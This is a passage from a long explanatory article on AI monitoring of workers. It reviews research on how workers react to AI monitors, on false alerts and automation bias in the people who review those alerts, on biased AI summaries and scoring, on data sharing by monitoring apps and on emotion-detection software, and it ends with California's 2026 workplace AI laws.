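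The monitor's behavior may have mattered more than whether it was imaginary. The aptitude app offered help with a test, while the Zoom account interrupted a creative task at three minutes to complain, however many ideas the group had. One student objected that it "wasn't that accurate" because they had been trying to write a lot. The human assistant delivered the same complaint on the same schedule and drew much less criticism, so people seem to have been harder on the AI. A monitor that complained only when a group was stuck might have annoyed them less.

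Participants' pay was not at stake in the Zoom studies, but it was in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025). In that experiment, 382 players of the video game Minecraft each had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. A manager watched through a character in the game and then rated the player beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned the player nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. The manager was either another player or a working algorithm that the game labelled as an AI program.

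One algorithm judged players by how quickly they progressed through the steps that lead to a pickaxe. It paid an average of 18 cents a round, compared with 29 cents from human managers. Yet players rated their treatment as equally fair under both, and their motivation did not clearly fall under the algorithm. With human managers, players rated lower than they thought they deserved felt much less fairly treated than those who got the rating they expected. The difference was smaller with this algorithm. Dong and colleagues think people may take a low rating less personally when it comes from a machine.

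This is close to what Raveendhran and Fast proposed, but here it worked against the workers, who accepted lower pay without feeling wronged. The result didn't hold for a second algorithm, which learned from people's ratings of game videos and paid only 11 cents. Workers found it less fair and lost motivation. Because this algorithm both paid less and judged differently, the experiment can't show which they minded. The players were also mostly young men who spent about 40 minutes on the job, and they couldn't talk to one another and discover that other managers paid more.

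Even so, these workers knew that an algorithm was evaluating them and setting their pay, and they showed none of the resistance to the first algorithm that the Zoom studies found. The type of task may be one reason. Progress towards a pickaxe has clear steps that a computer can time, but three minutes of silence may mean that a group is stuck or that everyone is thinking.

### When the circumstances disappear

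Decontextualisation can leave the reason for an act out of the record. Suppose a home-care worker spends 50 minutes on a half-hour visit because the client has had a fall. The record shows that the visit ran 20 minutes over. A supervisor who was there would know why, and one who wasn't could ask, but software that compares only start and finish times would treat the visit the same as an equally long one in which the worker watched television.

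van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, studied how this affects people's reactions. They surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, who do paid tasks through online platforms, in three waves. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance reported less trust, less fairness and more concern about privacy. These views in turn influenced whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it.

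When workers thought the surveillance ignored context, it did more damage to trust and fairness, as Schlund and Zitek's reasoning would predict. It had a smaller effect on privacy concerns, possibly because a record without circumstances reveals less about a person. The home-care record leaves out the client's fall, which makes the worker look slow but keeps the fall private. If this explanation is right, an employer can't easily fix both problems. A microphone in the client's home would show that the worker wasn't dawdling, but it would also record everything else the two of them said.

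The survey measured workers' beliefs about the surveillance and had no comparison group with human monitors. A manager who reads only a spreadsheet misses the same circumstances that the software misses. People may still object less to the manager, because they tend to overestimate how well other people understand their intentions.

### Monitors that process language

Schlund and Zitek collected their data before ChatGPT was released. Since then, many people have used software that can process an explanation in ordinary language, and they may no longer assume that a machine will misinterpret one.

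*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) tested reactions to this newer kind of software in November 2024. The researchers paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs of daily life, telling some that ChatGPT would grade the captions and others that a graduate student would. Graders judged how interesting and accurate each caption was and how much effort it showed, and the top 30% for each photograph earned a $1 bonus. People competed only against others with the same kind of grader, so they had no reason to worry about which kind was stricter.

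People writing for ChatGPT produced longer captions (251 characters on average, against 229) in less time (85 seconds, against 94). Human and AI graders both rated their captions 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations worse than others of the same length. But if graders tend to reward length, the captions may have been little worse overall. People writing for ChatGPT were also about twice as likely to paste in text (roughly 20% against 10%), which suggests they used outside help more often.

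This seems different from the resistance in the Zoom studies, where people produced less for the AI. The caption writers could win a bonus, and no one interrupted them to complain. They may have guessed that ChatGPT rewards length, much as other people present themselves as more analytical to an AI assessor. They may also have felt less embarrassed about giving a machine hasty work. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

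Employers have a strong financial reason to use AI graders, even if the work suffers slightly. Grading all the captions with AI took Almog and colleagues a day of programming and cost $11.67. Three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total.

But ChatGPT only graded finished captions, and no one could explain a choice to it. The Minecraft workers couldn't reply to their managers either, because Dong and colleagues switched off communication between them to keep the human and AI conditions comparable. These experiments don't show whether people would react better to a monitor they could explain themselves to.

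People might object either less or more to an AI monitor that can hold a conversation. If they object to AI because it misses the circumstances, they should object less to a system that asks the home-care worker why the visit ran over and includes the answer in its report. But conversation also makes a monitor seem more like a person, and Raveendhran and Fast warn that human-like features could bring back the fear of judgement that made people prefer software. The worker might also wonder whether the system believed the explanation and whether it would pass on something said in confidence.

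### When an AI watches and a manager gets the report

With many AI monitors at work, an AI collects the data and a human supervisor sees it. Raveendhran and Fast left open how people would react to this combination. They thought people might resist as soon as they knew a supervisor would see the data, or might not mind as long as the supervisor wasn't regularly involved.

Together, their results and Schlund and Zitek's predict that a worker would face both software that may miss the circumstances and a manager who may think less of them because of what the software reports. *Governing algorithms, empowering people*, a paper on AI in personnel management, argues more hopefully that a human in the process gives employees someone who can correct a mistake or hear an appeal.

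*Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) is the most direct test. A nationally representative sample of 2,172 Dutch adults read about a workplace introducing a new safety system. Depending on the version, human supervisors, an AI, or both together did the monitoring. The table shows how the two AI versions changed people's ratings of the job compared with human supervision, in standard deviations.

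| Rating of the job | AI only | AI with human supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Meaningfulness of the work | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Value of the job to society | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The combined system did almost the same as AI alone, although Nikolova had expected it to do better because workers would still have a person to deal with. People thought the AI systems would be as effective as human supervisors at improving safety, but less respectful of workers' privacy and dignity.

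The results don't support the hopeful argument, but they don't support the pessimistic one either, because adding a supervisor didn't make the ratings worse. The effects are also all small. With a difference of 0.12, if we randomly chose one person who read about the combined system and one who read about human supervision, the first would expect less satisfaction only about 53 times in 100. Most workers also share their employer's goal of preventing accidents, and people might care much more about who reads the report if it could cost them a bonus.

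In another group in the Minecraft experiment, human managers saw the algorithm's recommendation before rating each worker. They paid 26 cents a round, not reliably less than the 29 cents that unaided managers paid, and workers found a disappointing rating about as unfair as one from an unaided manager. But Dong and colleagues told these workers only that their manager was human. The workers' reactions show what may happen when an employer doesn't disclose the AI, and are weak evidence of how workers would react if they knew that software was advising their boss.

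Only the Dutch study tested how people react when they know that both an AI and a human supervisor are watching, and its participants imagined the job rather than doing it. We can only predict how people would react at work, with pay or discipline at stake, by inferring from experiments on other arrangements. A better test would use the same AI to monitor a group of paid workers, send a manager reports on half of them, and let some workers in each half add an explanation to the record. Their reactions would probably also depend on whether the manager read the explanation before acting on the report.

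## What happens between an AI alert and a supervisor's decision?

Employers that use AI to judge people often leave the final decision to a person, whose role matters most when the AI is wrong. If the AI monitors for something rare, most of its alerts will be false even if it is fairly accurate, so that person has to find the few true ones, often with only a score or a summary to go on.

### Why most alerts can be false

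Suppose an AI monitor reads the messages of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are leaking confidential files. It flags 90% of the leakers and 1% of the other 9,990 employees. This produces 9 correct alerts and about 100 false positives, which are alerts about employees who aren't leaking files. Of the roughly 109 alerts the supervisor receives, about one in twelve is correct.

The base rate, meaning how common the problem is among the people watched, makes most of the difference. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of true cases that the monitor flags and *f* the share of other people it flags. The share of alerts that are right is then

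*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The table keeps *s* at 90% and *f* at 1% and changes only the base rate.

| People with the problem, out of 10,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

The same monitor could work badly for finding leakers but well for finding calls where agents skipped a compulsory legal notice, if agents skip it on one call in ten. Its vendor could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy for leaks, because the monitor classifies 99% of the 10,000 employees correctly, but a monitor that never flagged anyone would be 99.9% accurate.

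The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied this reasoning to lie-detector tests, assuming they were more accurate than real ones probably are. If 10 of 10,000 employees were spies, between 95% and 99.5% of those who failed the test would be innocent. If half of 10,000 criminal suspects were guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty. The base rate affected these percentages more than the test's accuracy or the threshold for failing it.

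An employer can cut false alerts by flagging only the clearest cases, as the designers of the restaurant theft software did, but the monitor will then miss more real violations. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) warns that lie-detector tests that rarely accuse innocent people will not catch most major security violators.

False alerts also add up over time. If the monitor checked everyone each week and its errors were independent, about 41% of innocent employees would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, for example because their jobs involve sending unusual files. Fewer people would then be flagged, but a supervisor might take a long list of alerts about one person as proof of wrongdoing.

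An alert that is right one time in twelve can still be a good reason to look further. Suppose an investigator checks the file logs of all 109 flagged people, clears 95 of the 100 innocent ones and confirms 8 of the 9 leakers. Of the 13 people still under suspicion, 8 are guilty. This check works because the logs can show that the monitor was wrong. An investigator who reads only the monitor's summary is likely to repeat its mistakes.

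### Accepting alerts without checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) measured it in an experiment with 528 people in the United States. Participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers gave participants four minutes, about one for each qualified candidate, to match the pace of real recruitment.

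Without AI advice, participants showed no clear racial preference. For well-paid jobs, they chose more White than non-White candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them.

The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by letting the AI break a tie. The bias was visible only across many decisions. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment can't show whether people would have followed an obviously bad recommendation.

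Experts can follow advice that is plainly wrong, at least in medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms. For 12 of the mammograms, the researchers deliberately supplied a wrong AI rating. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

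A warning may not help much either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. Others had advice from an AI that used both, and the researchers warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The two groups were equally likely to follow the advice they received.

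Other research finds that people trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. One group followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing realistic tasks, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result.

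That is a reason to doubt that recruiters would copy an AI as closely as Wilson and colleagues' participants did, but it doesn't explain the radiologists. How easily people can check the AI's output may explain more. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' greenhouse-gas tables. They caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot.

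Supervisors who review alerts from AI monitors will often face errors of the last kind, for example when they have to decide whether a long silence on a call was rude.

Beck and colleagues also required half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants rejected fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. An employer that lets supervisors confirm an alert with one click but makes them write a justification for dismissing it should expect fewer dismissals, which will hurt many innocent people if most alerts are false.

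### Ignoring alerts

Overseers can also fail in the opposite way, through alert fatigue. They receive so many alerts, most of them false, that they stop investigating properly. In the leak example, an overseer who dismissed all 109 alerts unread would be right 92% of the time but miss every leaker.

The clearest field figures come from security operations centres, where analysts review software alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. According to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a typical large centre receives over 17,000 alerts a week, and analysts consider more than 51% of them false. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 35 people working full time.

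*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that only about 0.01% of daily alerts in one large operation were linked to a true attack. An analyst there would have to review about 10,000 alerts to find one linked to an attack, which would take more than 800 hours at the same speed. The 0.01% rate is much worse than the 51% would suggest, probably in part because an alert can correctly describe an odd event that is not an attack.

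These counts show that analysts have too much to review, but not whether alerts go unreviewed because analysts lack time or because they distrust the alerts. Hiring more analysts would help if the problem is time, but new staff who see thousands of false alerts may soon stop taking them seriously too.

Security teams also silence alerts by adding exceptions to the rules that trigger them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that these exceptions accumulate and persist. Each may have been sensible when someone added it. Suppose a company stops flagging large file transfers at night because its backups keep causing false alarms. It will also miss an employee who copies large files at night, and no alert will remind anyone that the exception exists.

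Whether overseers accept too many alerts or ignore too many may depend on who is harmed by a false one. A security analyst loses time to false alerts, which encourages the analyst to dismiss them. A manager who gives a clerk an undeserved warning may lose nothing, while one who dismisses a true theft alert may have to explain the loss. Managers who watch employees could therefore lean towards accepting alerts, even though those alerts are no more reliable than the analyst's. The studies above did not test this directly.

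### What a score or summary leaves out

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, includes an example of software that assesses job applicants. The software transcribes applicants' recorded answers to interview questions, evaluates them using what it learned from 1,000 earlier applicants, and scores each person from 0 to 100.

A recruiter who sees a score of 62 can't tell whether the applicant gave weak answers, spoke too quietly for the transcription or had an unusual career. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that relying on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision. A manager who might have asked whether a struggling employee deserved more training may instead ask whether the employee's score is above the cut-off.

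Summaries keep more detail than scores, but selective reporting by the monitor still limits what the overseer can find out, even if every sentence is true. *Catching One in Five* (2026) gives an example, though its software checked another AI's conversations with customers rather than an employee's. The software scored conversations in three categories. Of the 30 patterns of faulty behaviour that investigators had confirmed, 15 fitted none of these categories, including failures of safety and of recovery from mistakes. The software could write notes about suspected faults, but its official verdict caught none of the confirmed ones.

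The same could happen in a call centre that scores agents on greeting, politeness and speed. If an agent pressures a confused customer into buying insurance, the software may produce an accurate transcript and three good scores, so the manager would have no reason to open the transcript.

An overseer can check a statement in a summary against the recording, but has no statement to check when the summary leaves something out. Having a second AI review the summary may not solve this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI checkers on AI-written notes of medical consultations and found that the checkers verify what a note contains but miss what it omits. The consultations were acted or simulated, and real ones are messier, according to the study.

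### Errors in AI accounts of people

AI accounts of conversations can also be wrong about what they include. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) classifies the errors language models make when they summarise dialogue, including attributing words to the wrong speaker, putting turns in the wrong order, changing the meaning, and adding context from outside the conversation. A summary that attributes a customer's insult to the agent would read as smoothly as a correct one and could lead to a disciplinary case.

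Some errors are visible only when someone compares many reports. Researchers at the London School of Economics examined AI-generated summaries of social care case notes. The summaries used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women, and were more likely to omit similar needs in women or describe them in milder terms. A social worker could not see this pattern by reading one woman's summary.

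Call-centre scoring has similar problems. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 language models on 3,000 real transcripts. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had acknowledged the customer's concern. When the researchers changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the agent's name or how formally the agent spoke, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the answers reversed.

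Reversals can go in either direction, so these rates measure inconsistency but don't show which agents it disadvantages. Some reversals may be random, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. Human assessors are inconsistent too, and they usually listen to less than 5% of calls. Instructing the models to be fair helped only a little. The more accurate models were not consistently fairer, so an employer that chose its software by accuracy alone could end up with an unfair system.

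Telling the models how the agent had scored in the past had the largest effect, reversing up to 16.4% of answers. This matters for managers who look for a pattern before acting. If the software had access to the first of six low scores when it produced the other five, those five may partly repeat one mistake, so the six scores may be weaker evidence of a pattern than six independent ones.

### What makes human review more than a formality

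To catch errors, a reviewer needs the original record and preferably also cases that the AI did not select. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared ways of drawing up shortlists of job candidates and scored them for gender fairness, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699. Lists that recruiters chose from those recommendations scored 0.791, and lists they made by searching without AI scored 0.813. The fairest lists came from recruiters who went through the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves.

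Access to the evidence is not enough to stop people from following an AI, though. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment still followed it with every résumé in front of them, and the radiologists did the same with the mammograms in front of them.

Lack of time is an obvious explanation. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, says overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025). If checking one alert properly takes an hour, the 109 alerts in the leak example would take nearly three working weeks.

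The evidence that more time improves review is fairly weak. In Beck and colleagues' study, time had almost no direct correlation with accuracy. Taking longer was associated with higher accuracy only when the researchers controlled for differences such as age and attitudes to AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which concerns AI advice in pathology, describes earlier findings on time pressure as ambiguous and suggests that the effect depends on the task. More time probably helps little when a supervisor has only a score to look at. Beck and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants.

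Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the AI and guidance on when to use it. In a study by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals were free to reject any recommendation. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Only 13 people took part in these sessions, but their answers suggest why formal authority may go unused, since a supervisor who believes head office trusts the software takes a personal risk by contradicting it.

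A related problem arises when people are responsible for an AI tool's output but have no guidance on how to check it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied AI tools that transcribe and summarise social workers' conversations. The study included 39 interviews with social workers and managers across 17 local authorities, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. According to an extract in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, the social workers took full responsibility for the tools' output but disagreed widely about how reliable the tools were and what a human check involved. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, writing for the institute, accepts that the tools could give social workers much more time with the people in their care. Checking every summary thoroughly would use up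 some of that time, so an employer that counts on the full saving is in effect assuming that little checking takes place.

A hearing can supply facts that the monitor didn't record. One researcher told GAO that a hotel housekeeper may be reprimanded for not finishing a room when the problem was a lack of towels.

Uber drivers went to court over the lack of a hearing before the company permanently closed their accounts. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków investigated each signal of possible fraud before a permanent closure. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, there was no example of the team talking to a driver after a first warning and temporary block, then basing its final decision on that conversation. The court ordered Uber to give drivers the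 data behind the decisions so they could check them. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers, points out that the lower court had accepted Uber's account of its human review. The courts' disagreement suggests that it is hard to tell from outside whether a review is real.

The judgment concerned what Uber could prove, so it does not show how many of the drivers were innocent. There is also no good experiment on how many false alerts a hearing would correct. The main reason to hold a hearing is the kind of information the watched person has. A hearing will help the housekeeper more than an employee whose alert came from an unexplained score, because that employee doesn't know what to rebut.

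Finally, reviewers need to learn when they were wrong. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, some participants began with three wrong suggestions and others with three correct ones, and both groups performed about equally well afterwards. But participants had to recognise the early errors themselves, so telling reviewers about their mistakes might still help.

Employers can identify false alerts by following up each one, but missed cases are much harder to find. In the leak example, the monitor misses one leaker among the 9,891 people it does not flag. An employer that investigated 500 of them at random would have about a 5% chance of including that person. It could better estimate how often leaks are missed by staging some and counting how many are reported to the overseer. A random sample works well for common problems, such as unhelpful calls.

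The employer can also use the expected share of false alerts to check the reviewers. If about 11 in 12 leak alerts are false, a careful reviewer should dismiss most of them. A reviewer who confirms half of the 109 alerts is accusing at least 45 innocent people.

### When a human decision makes a bad system look acceptable

Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), arguing that rules requiring a human decision can do harm. These rules assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the rules leave most errors in place while giving officials a reason to approve systems they could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, officials can also blame the person who confirmed the decision.

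The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from Gaudeul and colleagues' study that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. In the United States, Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that policymakers are quickly adopting human review as the default safeguard, and argues that it needs much closer scrutiny.

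One reply to Green is that imperfect review is better than none. The recruiters who chose from the AI's recommendations made the shortlists fairer, although they did not remove the bias. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the employer would have done without the rule. Suppose a monitor leads to 100 undeserved warnings a year and human review prevents 30 of them. If the employer would have used the monitor anyway, the review spares 30 people. If the employer's lawyers allowed the monitor only because review was promised, the other 70 people receive warnings because of that promise. A fair comparison would also subtract the undeserved warnings that supervisors would have given without any AI, but few employers are likely to know that number.

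## Who gains power when employers use AI monitors?

An AI monitor can give an employer more power over workers even if every alert is accurate. Suppose each shop assistant breaks a minor rule about once a week, for example by returning late from a break, and the manager notices and records one lapse in 25, or about two a year per assistant. Software that catches every lapse would record about 50. If company policy allows dismissal after five, the manager could dismiss almost anyone within five or six weeks. The manager probably wouldn't want to dismiss the whole staff, but an assistant who complains about the rota would have reason to worry about being singled out.

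*When ‘Bossware’ Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025), written for the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, lists among the powers employers gain the ability to use software to flag infractions that human managers would probably have missed and to add up minor ones automatically.

The balance of power between employer and worker depends on who can see whom, who sets the standard, who can contest a finding, who can leave, and who may reuse the data. A law or contract can correct an imbalance in one of these without changing the others.

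With older forms of monitoring, workers could often watch their supervisors too. Workers in the Chinese phone factory could see managers coming, but someone working from home in front of Teleperformance's webcam cannot see the manager who receives the photographs.

### Who sets the standard

The pharmacist whose managers timed her appointments could judge how long a patient needed, but her managers decided what counted as too long. GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, interviewed 11 organisations for a September 2025 review, and seven said employers can use flawed productivity benchmarks. Employers usually set a benchmark by measuring a group of workers, which may include too few women, older workers or people with disabilities.

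Suppose a warehouse measures a group of young pickers, who average 100 items an hour, and requires everyone to reach 90% of that, or 90 items. Pickers over 55 average 88, so the typical older picker fails. If a third of the measured group had been over 55, its average would have been 96 and the requirement about 86, so the same older picker would pass, even though the scanner counts correctly in both cases.

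Four organisations also told GAO that some tools don't count parts of the job, such as reading, research or helping colleagues. Seven said that monitoring productivity can push people to work faster and get hurt. One researcher gave the example of delivery drivers who take risks to meet time limits that don't allow for traffic. Four studies in the review found a higher risk of injury. Eight linked constant surveillance to worse mental health, and six linked worse mental health to secrecy about how employers use the technology.

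Monitoring may also affect some workers more than others. Of 26 studies on employment opportunities, five found negative effects for women, and two found that some tools could misjudge the performance of Black workers. One researcher pointed out that software can't measure the work of building relationships, which women often do, so women may miss promotions.

GAO's evidence is more useful for identifying harms than for measuring how common they are. GAO interviewed six research organisations, three advocacy groups (one of them part of the AFL-CIO union federation) and two trade associations, both from the security industry. When it reports that seven of these groups mentioned a problem, it is counting informed opinions. It also found 249 studies published between 2020 and 2024, set aside 67 as irrelevant and rejected 60 for weak methods. Many of the remaining 122 relied on self-reported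 data, few used clinical measures, and few followed people over time. The finding on flawed benchmarks rests mainly on the interviews, though GAO also cites a study which found that older workers could struggle to meet benchmarks developed without enough older workers.

### Contesting a finding or leaving the job

Uber drivers had to go to court to get the data behind their closed accounts, and many workers have even less chance of a hearing. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) describes *Bossware Comes to California*, an October 2026 report that draws on accounts from 25 workers in industries including healthcare, warehousing, software engineering and cleaning. Víctor Sánchez, who directs one of the organisations behind the report, says that some workers lost their jobs and could not object because no one had made clear whom they could speak to.

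The coalition of research and labour organisations that published the report wants a right of appeal, a right to see and correct data, and limits on intrusive monitoring, so it had little reason to look for contented workers. Detailed accounts from 25 people can show that a practice exists and how it feels to the people subjected to it, but they can't support Lansing's conclusion that such software is widespread. The national survey in which 68.5% of workers reported electronic monitoring is better evidence for that, though it doesn't separate AI from older tools.

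A worker who can't contest a finding may still be able to quit, but quitting offers little protection if other employers monitor the same way. UC Riverside's policy brief *AI Workplace Surveillance* reports that Amazon and other large logistics employers in California's Inland Empire, a warehouse region east of Los Angeles, increasingly rely on automated monitoring and productivity tracking. Someone who leaves one warehouse there because of its quotas may find similar quotas at the next.

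Agency theory predicts a further loss for workers. In the earlier example, an employer that detected one lapse in a hundred had to make the job worth $2,000 more than the worker's next best option. If an AI monitor detects one lapse in ten, $200 is enough. The employer could then cut pay or let conditions worsen until the job is only slightly better than that option. The worker would lose less by quitting than before, but only because the job had become worse. The 2022 meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues did not examine pay, so this is still a prediction from theory.

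Monitoring data may also reveal how much a worker would put up with before leaving. Lansing describes "surveillance wages", in which an employer uses predictive software to estimate the lowest pay each person would accept. Suppose three workers would stay for $18, $20 and $22 an hour. An employer that needs all three but doesn't know each person's minimum has to pay each of them $22, or $66 an hour in total. If it can predict the minimums, it pays $60, and the workers together earn $6 an hour less for the same work. No one knows how many employers do this.

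### Who else receives the data

Workers' data can also leave the company. In a 2026 study described by Northeastern University, researchers tested nine monitoring services, including Hubstaff, Time Doctor 2 and When I Work. They signed up as an employer, set up the service for workers, logged in as an employee and captured everything the website or app sent to outside companies.

All nine services passed on identifying details, such as a worker's name, email address and employer. The researchers recorded 121 instances, and the recipients included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the advertising company AppLovin. The services also sent information about online activity, such as the web pages a worker visited, to 145 outside domains. A third of the services could track a worker's precise location at any time, potentially after the worker had clocked out.

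Some descriptions of the study slightly overstate it. The university's announcement refers to hundreds of outside companies, but one company can own several of the 145 domains, as Google does with google.com and googletagmanager.com. The headline of Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) mentions a Russian search engine, Yandex, which Northeastern names only as a recipient of online activity. Some transfers may also have an ordinary purpose, since another recipient, Stripe, processes payments.

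The study shows that the employer is not the only one to gain. It doesn't establish that anyone used the data to judge a worker, because the researchers could see data leaving a service but not what the recipients did with it. They found that the services did not clearly disclose the sharing and may in some cases have broken their own privacy policies, so many employers probably don't know about it either.

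If another company turned such data into a score and sold it, a worker could not escape a bad record by changing jobs. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, advised that employers who buy surveillance-based scores generally need the worker's consent and have to tell workers how to dispute errors, according to GAO. The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, on which the guidance was based, still applies, but workers now have less official help in using it.

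### Software that listens for emotion

Some call centres use software that infers how agents feel from how their voices sound. A California Legislature analysis describes a product from Verint, formerly called Cogito, that monitored call-centre workers for the insurers MetLife and Humana. It checked whether workers sounded happy and receptive, and reported to supervisors which workers had received the most suggestions from the software.

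Such a report can depend on three inferences. Software can measure fairly directly how fast and how loudly someone speaks. Predicting whether a customer will hear that voice as friendly is harder, because this depends on the customer and the conversation. Inferring whether the agent feels irritated is harder still, since people can sound cheerful when they are miserable and flat when they are concentrating.

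Counting the suggestions can also mislead supervisors. Suppose one agent at a life insurer takes calls from people reporting a death, and another changes customers' addresses. The first agent should sound sombre, so software set to favour a happy tone will keep correcting her. A supervisor who sees only the totals would conclude that she needs coaching. One researcher told GAO that tone-recognition software could penalise workers in this way, and another said that emotion monitoring may wrongly detect negative emotions more often in workers of some races.

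The EU's AI Act restricts inferences about emotion partly because of doubts about their scientific basis, including that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. This is a general judgement, not a test of the software that MetLife and Humana used. Comparing that software's output with customers' ratings would test whether it predicts customers' impressions, but not whether it detects what agents feel. An employer that wants to know how customers were treated doesn't need to know what the agent felt and could ask the customers.

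Workers are likely to respond by changing the emotions they show. In *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 US workers and found that people may manage the emotions they display to keep their real ones private. GAO's review lists the same paper among three studies that link surveillance to greater fatigue. Fifteen interviews can't show how common managing emotions this way is, but people similarly tried to seem more analytical when an AI assessed them. If it is common, supervisors will learn less and less from the reports about how their staff are coping.

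According to one study in GAO's review, emotion-scoring software could flag women as behaving inappropriately when they disagree with a manager, and an employer could cite the flag to justify firing them.

### Employers' reasons

Employers have legitimate reasons to monitor, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

Safety is probably the most widely accepted reason for monitoring. Wearable sensors can warn oil workers about chemicals or extreme heat, and people who work alone in remote places may feel less anxious if the company will know when they need help. Thirteen studies in GAO's review found that monitoring can reduce the risk of injury, but these include a paper on designing an antenna for tracking tags and a test of whether a set of sensors for construction workers was feasible. It is easier to show that a device can detect danger than that it reduces injuries.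 Two of the thirteen are also among the four studies that GAO cites for a higher risk of injury, which suggests that the effect depends largely on whether the employer uses the data to remove hazards or to make people work faster.

The restaurant study provides stronger field evidence for monitoring theft. But the software it examined flagged only blatant cases of a specific kind of theft, so its success doesn't justify watching everything servers do.

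The law requires some employers to monitor their workers. Trucking companies, for example, must log drivers' hours, whether or not this makes the roads safer. This legal duty justifies collecting the record, but a company that also uses the record to rank its drivers needs a separate justification.

Monitoring people who work from home has the weakest support. The pooled studies found no improvement in average performance, and activity is easy to fake. A manager who never sees the staff may reasonably want to know that they are working, and Wells Fargo's allegations of simulated keyboard activity show that the worry has some basis. Where a job produces something a manager can check within a week or two, checking that is usually better than monitoring activity. Employers have a real problem when a job has no such product, but a record of mouse movements does little to solve it.

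### California's new laws

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed four laws on AI at work. Three concern monitoring and automated discipline, and the fourth, SB 951, makes employers disclose in layoff notices when AI has replaced the jobs. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's union federation sponsored SB 947 and SB 951, and that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both bills over compliance costs and potential penalties.

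SB 947 mainly affects who can contest a finding. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision and may not use an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also notify the employee in writing and, on request, describe the employee's data that the system used.

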